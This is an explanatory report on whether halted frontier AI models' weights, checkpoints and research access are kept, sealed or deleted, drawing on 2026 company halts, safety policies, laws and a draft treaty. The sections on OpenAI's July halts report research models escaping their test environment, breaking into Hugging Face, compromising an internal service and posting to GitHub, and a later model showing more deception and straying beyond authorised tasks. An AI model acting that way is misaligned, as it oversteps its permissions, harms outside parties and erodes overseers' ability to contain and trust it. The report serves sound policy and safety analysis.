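# Model weights and safety research during a halt in frontier AI training

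## What does a training halt leave behind?

A training halt is a decision to stop specified training of an AI model, for a fixed period or with no end date. Governments and AI companies argue about halts to the training of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. When training stops, everything it has produced so far stays in files on the developer's machines, and sometimes on other companies' machines. Someone has to decide whether the developer keeps those files, locks them away or destroys them, and whether researchers may go on testing and studying the model. AI companies had to make these decisions in 2026, and the members of any international AI laboratory would also have to make them.

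### How developers make a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm rather than a programmer sets the weights, repeatedly adjusting them by small amounts to reduce the model's mistakes. The model consists of the resulting weights and the code that runs them.

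The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean a large body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the longest stage, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet refined for use. Post-training refines it through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a high score.

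Inference is running the finished model without changing its weights. A developer may run the model only for its own staff (internal deployment) or offer it to customers.

A halt can come at any point in this sequence. If it comes late in pre-training, the developer is left with a base model that has most of its knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If it comes during post-training, the developer probably has something close to a product.

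Few developers publish how long each stage of training takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for a model of 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes everything it trains. Pre-training took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 chips, and post-training took about 9 more. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. This produced a better model, which they released as Olmo 3.1. By their figures, those three weeks used roughly a ninth of the chip time that pre-training had used. As long as a model's files exist, then, someone with far less computing power than the original run needed can train it further.

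### What is on the disks

Large training runs crash often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day, and that 419 of them were unexpected. To avoid starting again each time, engineers regularly save a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint. For them, resuming after a halt is therefore the same operation as resuming after a crash, but with a longer gap.

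NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for one of its training toolkits, lists what a checkpoint contains. Besides the weights, it includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. In Adam, the most common family of algorithms, these are two averages, one of the recent corrections to the weight and one of the squares of those corrections. The algorithm uses them to set how far to move the weight next. The checkpoint also records the run's position in its data and training schedule, and the state of the random-number generator, so that the run can resume where it stopped.

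Two settings in the toolkit matter for a halt. By default it keeps every intermediate checkpoint, so a run leaves a trail of earlier versions behind it unless the engineers choose to prune them. And by default it responds to an orderly request to stop by finishing the current step, writing a fresh checkpoint and only then shutting down. An order to halt can thus produce the newest and most valuable copy of the model. (If a crash or power cut interrupts the saving itself, the software ignores the incomplete copy and falls back on the previous complete one.)

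Copies accumulate for other reasons too. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recovery data in the memory of each machine, duplicates it in the memory of a neighbouring machine, and sends full snapshots to remote storage. Only the remote snapshots survive when the power goes off, and remote storage of this kind is ordinary practice in the industry. Experiments also produce related models. The Olmo team ran its fine-tuning four times in parallel with different settings, and at an earlier stage trained two versions side by side before merging them. So "the model" named in a halt order may in practice be several related models, saved at different stages of training.

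Besides checkpoints, a training run leaves behind training data, code and logs. Ettinger and colleagues released all of these for Olmo 3, including 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned source text for pre-training. Their release is about the best public inventory of what a run leaves behind. Frontier companies presumably hold similar material, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about how those companies develop their most advanced models, and least of all about models in internal use. A regulator would therefore depend on the developer to list everything that a halt should cover.

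Finally, a halt leaves behind the working copies of the weights, which are used to answer questions. Customers who use a model over the internet normally hold no weights themselves and send requests to a server that does. That server may belong to a company other than the developer. For example, the software company Cursor built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor used K2.5 through a platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot had also published the weights for anyone to download, and a halt cannot recall weights that have been published.

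### How large the files are

The size of a checkpoint is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes stored for each one. Han and colleagues describe the usual case, where the working copy of the weights uses 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes each. During training, Adam also needs a 32-bit master copy of every weight, because many of the corrections are too small to register in 16 bits. It also keeps two 32-bit running averages for each weight, which together with the master copy add 12 bytes per weight.

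| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average of recent corrections | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 terabytes |

*LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for trimming checkpoints, gives the same ratio, with a full checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. This ratio is a convention that engineers can change. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that storing the optimizer state in 16-bit numbers halves its memory use. If the master copy stayed at 32 bits, the trillion-weight checkpoint would shrink to about 10 terabytes.

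A trillion weights is no longer an extreme case. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, and Kimi (2026) announced a successor, K3, with 2.8 trillion. At 2 bytes per weight, K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint would take up about 39. A hundred full checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take up 1,400 terabytes, enough to fill a storage system, but the weights alone take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

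### What a holder can do with them

Someone with the weights, the code and enough chips can run, study and fine-tune the model without the optimizer state. They can study it through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, and through interpretability research, which looks inside the model for the mechanisms behind its behaviour.

A good deal of heavier training can also start from existing weights, without continuing the original run. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and gave it further pre-training on a large body of mostly computer code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. This produced a coding model that Cursor places at the frontier for such tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* recounts how the company then used the same method for its next version.

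Resuming a run exactly, so that it follows the path it would have followed without the stop, requires the full checkpoint. It is less clear how much is lost by resuming inexactly, and papers disagree. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential to restarting successfully. *LLMTailor* warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, which makes sense because the algorithm has to take its first steps with no record of how large a step is suitable for each weight.

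However, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) includes a small experiment in which training continued from a checkpoint for 5,000 steps, either with the saved optimizer state or with a blank one. The blank version finished with a perplexity of 23.27 and the saved one with 23.92. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, so discarding the state helped slightly. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* reports that deliberately wiping the state at intervals, together with a change in rounding, improved the final result when the state was stored in low-precision numbers. Its tests include models of 60 million and 100 million weights, around ten thousand times smaller than the trillion-weight example, and a frontier run may well be more sensitive to losing the state. Still, these results and Cursor's experience suggest that a missing optimizer state should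 not be relied on to keep anyone from restarting. They would be unable to resume the run exactly, and the early steps might be unstable.

### Freeze, seal or delete

Three things can happen to the files of a halted model. In a *freeze*, the developer keeps the weights and may run them, but may not train them further. In *sealed retention*, the weights survive in a form that no party can open, copy or run alone, for instance because they are encrypted and several parties each hold a part. *Deletion* means destroying every known copy of the weights and checkpoints, though copies can be in so many places that some may be missed.

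A developer could make a different choice for each file. It could delete the optimizer state and intermediate checkpoints, seal the newest version, and leave an older, weaker one in service with customers. Or it could freeze the final weights for its safety team and delete everything else. Such mixtures are attractive because the files have different uses, but they are easy to undermine because copies of the same weights are interchangeable. A model is only as restricted as its least protected copy, so sealing the developer's copy achieves nothing if a hosting company goes on running another.

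An order to "stop training" doesn't determine what happens to a model's weights. It only forbids changing them, so a company could comply while serving the halted model to millions of customers or using it in-house to write code for its successor. It could also comply by deleting the weights. Testing a model for dangerous abilities only requires running it, so a literal ban on training permits such tests. But some safety research involves training. For example, researchers have to fine-tune a model to find out whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Whether that breaks the halt depends on whether the order covers one particular run or all training of the model. Neither kind of research is possible if the developer has deleted the weights.

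### A laboratory that is easier to stop than to use

These gaps would matter most in a joint laboratory, which several countries would own and govern together, voting on training, halting and deployment. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* was an early proposal for one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more detailed, though it concedes that its specifics are almost certainly wrong. (It uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Under its plan, deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders it suggests, four could block a deployment. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, chiefly as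 a guard against the United States seizing the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also recommends making it easier to halt than to proceed, in this case for a project under the US government alone. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, but resuming it would take a supermajority of the board. The reasoning is that a mistaken deployment may be irreversible, while a mistaken halt only loses some time. Under such rules, however, halts may be frequent, and some may last for months while the members argue. The members would therefore need to agree beforehand who stores the model during a halt and who may run it.

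## What did AI companies do with their models when they halted work in 2026?

Two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), halted or postponed parts of their work between June and December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both as holding back some releases and OpenAI as also pausing some work, but added that "neither is stopping." The companies have published a good deal about what they stopped and when they resumed, but much less about what they did with the model weights.

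### A government order to withdraw two models

The first case began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice.

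The order took two finished models away from customers. There is no public record of a halt to training or of what Anthropic did with the weights. The company must have kept them, because 19 days is too short to retrain two frontier models. It is also not publicly known whether Anthropic's researchers or outside testers could still use the models during that time. An order aimed at customers can easily shut out researchers too if its drafters don't provide for them.

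### The model that OpenAI quarantined

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model of about the same size, also took part.

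According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July and stopped the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model and of other models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had missed and was still handling a little traffic.

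OpenAI needed six more days to find a copy that was in use, even though it had full access to its own systems and teams across the company working on the response. An idle copy on a disk would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. It also began "rekeying" the checkpoints, which normally means replacing the encryption keys so the old ones no longer work. This is stricter than a freeze, because staff can't run the model freely. It is less strict than sealed retention, because OpenAI still holds the files and, as far as outsiders can tell, the keys.

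The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported that OpenAI said the model had been "mothballed". OpenAI has not announced that it has deleted the model or returned it to use. The technical report allows for a return, because OpenAI decides whether to re-enable models one workload at a time, with restrictions on network access and extra monitoring.

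Research on the incident went ahead. OpenAI's investigators reviewed the records of the model's training and testing, and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an independent investigation of its behaviour. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the outside investigators could run the quarantined model or only study what it had already done.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol more mildly. It reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and says it treated them differently because the tests ran without the safeguards that surround the models customers use. When OpenAI later ran one of those safeguards on records of the incident, the safeguard flagged many of the dangerous actions. This may well justify the different treatment. But quarantining a research prototype costs no revenue, so the case is a poor guide to what OpenAI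 would do with a model that earned most of its income.

An earlier, shorter halt had failed. OpenAI took an internal service offline on 5 July and made repairs after agents (models working through tasks on their own) had compromised it. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the activity that ended at Hugging Face began the next day. The leaders handling the repair did not know everything the agents had been doing, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the voting rules proposed for a joint laboratory, this makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

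Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case from about the same time, in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The article does not discuss that model's weights.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI also halted work on models that had no part in the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

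OpenAI counted reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because a model often uses tools during them and sometimes has access to a network, so it can do damage before anyone releases it. The company announced no halt to pre-training, which mostly involves predicting text and gives a model far less opportunity to act.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the pause so that it could check how the models behaved and test its new safeguards before starting the big run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that other research and work on customer products also continued. She writes that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety.

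The disruption also affected safety research. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, which presumably included some safety tests. Staff then checked each workload before letting it resume. For models with the strongest cyber abilities, they first moved safety work and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) into the newly secured environments. The new rules also increased the computing needed for this research, as OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers.

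OpenAI has not said where it kept the weights from the paused runs. It evidently kept them in usable form, since it went on testing its latest models and training at a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, 39 days after the company traced the break-in to its own models. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

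### Astra's restriction and release

The pause affected models including Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

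OpenAI put Astra's weights under stronger protection and encryption, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still paused, while others had met the requirements and continued under monitoring. The company also planned for government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model while the restriction was in place, and said it would recommend security controls to outside partners running the riskier tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

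On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, which it planned "soon". A small group of testers would get fuller access first, and customers would then get the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. By the end of the month there were reports of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that OpenAI had meant to release in October.

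This speed was possible because OpenAI had kept the model and could keep improving it. As part of the remedy, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect security restrictions. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to take them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A strict ban on all training would have left Astra as it was on 7 August, including any faults.

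These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI also decided on the release. They are decent evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol in those tests. It is harder to say whether 25 days was long enough.

### OpenAI's autumn delays

The sources give less detail about what happened after that. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That description fits the July incident, so Lotz may be referring to the summer halt but dating it too late. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, which suggests a new delay. Lotz does not give the delay's length or mention the weights.

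On 28 September, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI halted the release, but there is no public information on whether it kept training the model, gave researchers access to it or kept its weights. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It is unclear whether OpenAI built it from the shelved model, but if so, the shelved model was released in a later version within about two months.

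The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also asked how people should use a pause if they got one. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's favoured slowing deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. His approach requires someone to keep the model and give researchers access to it.

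### Anthropic's postponed pre-training

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January 2027. In the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that its main purpose was to improve alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", and that no incident had prompted it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

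Anthropic kept its existing Claude models available. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic has not said publicly where it keeps any finished but unreleased models, or who may use them.

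The postponed model had no weights to store because its pre-training had not begun. A halt at this stage leaves no checkpoint to steal or secretly resume training from, and no new model to study. It is the simplest kind of halt to manage, but it does not address the models a company already has.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, six weeks of its work now corresponds to about twelve weeks then. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pre-training and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably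 bring out a whistleblower. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the suspicion is correct. The transfer of staff is better evidence of a real change in priorities than the dates are, since a company that only wanted to relabel its schedule would gain nothing by moving a hundred engineers.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei considers current models an enormous source of such knowledge. By this argument, a slowdown is valuable largely because it gives researchers time to study models that already exist. He added that "pacing" did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",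 partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It also announces a trial 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop its successors.

### Why these halts say little about a binding one

| Case | What stopped | What continued | The weights | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two models, June | Customer access | No public detail on research access | Anthropic must have kept them | 1 July, after 19 days |
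| OpenAI's internal model, July | All training and inference | Investigation of its behaviour | Restricted storage at OpenAI | None announced |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, July and August | Runs on models for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller training, evaluations, products | Apparently still usable at OpenAI | Two weeks; 28 August for the largest run |
| Astra, August | Work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | Stronger protection at OpenAI | Judged ready for release by 1 September |
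| OpenAI's delay, September | Training of its most powerful models | No public detail | No public detail | No public date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned October release | No public detail | No public detail | None announced; GPT-6.2 came out in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Start of pre-training | Existing models, safety work | None yet | January 2027 at the earliest |

Neither company has announced deleting a model in any of these cases. Where the location of the weights is known or easy to infer, the developer kept them and could use them again without anyone else's agreement. Most of the halts with known dates lasted weeks. The exception is the quarantined research model, which OpenAI had never planned to sell.

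The companies' decisions to keep their weights are not evidence that developers can safely do so in every halt. These companies intended to resume, and a company that plans to resume in two weeks has no commercial reason to destroy its most valuable asset. But a halt among states might have no end date, and each government would have to worry about what the others were doing with the models they had kept.

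The short durations are also weak evidence, because competition limits how long one company will wait. According to Axios, Anthropic in February dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. A binding agreement would ease that pressure by stopping rivals as well, so states might sustain a much longer halt than any company did in 2026. But they would also have more to gain from breaking it, since a secret restart gives the largest advantage when everyone else has stopped.

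Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. He would pause first to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause, but his September plan also includes coordination between governments. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating across companies and countries (Forlini). OpenAI later promised in a policy statement to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

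The cases are better evidence on practical matters. OpenAI showed that a developer can stop its riskiest training, keep some safety work going and resume the rest in order of priority. It also showed how easily a checkpoint can be left running by mistake. OpenAI was able to correct that mistake privately on 29 July and carry on. In a halt among states, the other governments would want to know why the checkpoint had been running and how anyone could be sure that no others still were.

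## What do company policies, laws and draft treaties say should happen to the weights?

Rules that could govern a halted model mostly concern what people do with it, such as training it, releasing it or selling access to it. Few concern the weights themselves, and those that do usually let the developer keep them. Anthropic had a policy of deleting weights it could not protect, but dropped it in February 2026. American regulators have made companies delete models, though as a penalty for misusing people's data. The most detailed draft treaty lets developers keep their existing models but limits further training, which comes close to a freeze. None of these texts provides for sealed retention.

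### Anthropic's deletion clause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

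Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the protections matched the model's abilities, so storing a model needed the same kind of justification as releasing it. This makes sense because a thief can copy a model's weights even if the model isn't deployed.

The deletion clause applied when a model needed the protections of ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels, and the company could not provide them at once. A model would need them if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that were quicker to set up but gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, the company wrote, "we will delete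 model weights." It would also pause the pre-training of any model that was becoming at least as capable, until the company's security was good enough.

Anthropic planned a milder response for a model that was secure but too easy to misuse. It would give customers a weaker model until the safeguards were ready, then restore the original. A company can't take back stolen weights the way it can restore a withdrawn model.

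The deletion clause referred only to the ASL-3 security standard, although more capable models would need tougher security under the policy. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to resist criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees. The standard did not cover government programmes that target the company specifically, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic could therefore have met the standard and kept weights that a determined government could steal. Theft by governments is the most important threat in a halt agreed between governments. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would have decided for themselves whether an interim measure was adequate. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to delete weights, and it has never announced using the clause.

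Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, contains neither the deletion clause nor the condition on storing models. Its change log lists the smaller revisions since February, and none of them concerns deletion, so Anthropic must have removed the clause in the rewrite.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite, its worry about pausing while rivals go ahead, applies to deletion with extra force, because a developer that deletes its best model falls further behind than one that merely pauses. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. (By then Anthropic had also promised to preserve the weights of the public models it retires.)

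The commitment to pause still stands, but with conditions. It covers only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. It has no duty to delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It was probably using this freedom when it postponed pre-training in November.

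Version 3.4 has no rule for the weights during a delay. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover the models it has released and the riskiest of those it uses internally. A stored model that nobody runs falls outside that requirement, so it could drop out of public view even though someone could still steal it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The policies of the other two leading American developers are less specific about the weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. It doesn't prescribe what happens to the weights during the halt, so OpenAI could decide for itself how to store and use Astra in August 2026.

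Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security for the weights at each level of dangerous capability, partly because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. It doesn't say what the company would do with weights it couldn't protect to that level. Under both frameworks, the developer keeps the weights by default and decides for itself who may use them.

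### Laws that take a model out of use

Legislators have focused more on switching models off. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and any derived versions that the developer controlled. Developers would have needed this ability before they began training.

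A full shutdown would have been stricter than a freeze, because nobody at the company could have kept running the model. But the definition did not require the developer to delete the stored model. As introduced in February 2024, the bill would have let a court order the deletion of a model and its weights, but the legislature removed that wording before passing the bill. The definition also covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to weights that other people had already downloaded.

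California did enact a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. A halted model would normally be unreleased, so this requirement would cover its weights. The law doesn't limit how long a developer may keep them.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a recall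 would return the weights to the company that made them. That is sensible when customers have a faulty product, but it does little if the worry is what the developer itself might do with the model. The power is also a poor fit for a model whose training stopped before release, since there is nothing on the market to recall.

The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes closer to a rule for stored weights. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories must maintain security until they have published the weights or securely deleted them. They may therefore keep a halted model indefinitely, as long as they keep it secure. Like the old Anthropic rule, the code treats stored weights as a risk for as long as they exist, but it never requires a developer to delete them because of poor security.

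The most far-reaching American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November the magazine *Reason* claimed in a headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. If that reading is right, companies already own systems that the bill would outlaw. They could keep switched-off copies if the bill bans only building or running such systems, but if it bans possessing them, companies would have to delete the weights or hand them over to someone with permission to hold them.

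### Deletion as a penalty

US regulators have ordered model deletion several times, though never to enforce a halt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has done so when a company built a model from data it had no right to use. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system, along with any algorithms built from them, and to tell other companies to delete theirs.

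The FTC reasons that a company should not profit from data it took improperly, and that deleting the data alone would leave the company with the most valuable thing it had made from them. This reasoning does not depend on the model's danger or any research value it might have. Those matter most in a halt over safety, so the FTC's cases offer little guidance on whether to delete a frontier model. They do show that an American agency can obtain the deletion of a trained model, and that lawyers can write an order covering models "derived from" a given source. A halt order would need similar wording to cover all the checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model.

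These were specialised models, and the companies could carry on without them or had already closed the service that used them. A frontier developer would resist deleting its models much harder. In its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* requested the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles. If a court granted such a request, researchers would lose those models for reasons unrelated to safety. Checking that a company had erased every copy would be another problem.

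### A treaty that lets old models run

The fullest draft treaty on halting AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The agreement would still let people use the most capable existing models.

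The agreement limits training by the amount of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). It prohibits any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

Models made before the agreement fall under a stricter limit. Scher and colleagues classify any further training of such a model as post-training and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Without this rule, a developer could train an existing frontier model with another 10^24 FLOP, which would probably produce something more dangerous than a new model trained from scratch on the same budget.

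For a developer with a half-trained frontier model, this would be close to a permanent halt. If the agreement took effect during pre-training, the rest of the run would presumably count as post-training of an existing model. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest run the agreement permits on any of them would use less than 1% of 10^25 FLOP. The developer could keep its checkpoint but could not lawfully complete the run unless the overseeing body made an exception.

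Still, 10^23 FLOP is enough to change a model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses a trillion weights for every token could train on about 17 billion more tokens, which is ample for many kinds of fine-tuning. By the draft's own figures, a data centre with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could do this in about 17 minutes. A country that wanted to cheat would therefore need to hide a large computing project only briefly, and inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously. The draft also sets its limits per run and has no express rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Unless negotiators add one, a developer could divide a long run into permitted pieces.

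### Why MIRI accepts existing models

The main reason is that no government could stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A government could stop people from making large changes to these models, because that takes many chips, and chips are easier to find than files.

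They also judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They wanted to preserve the benefits of those models, and they expected checking how people use a model to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. They warn that controls on training are enough only if the halt comes early, because once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well.

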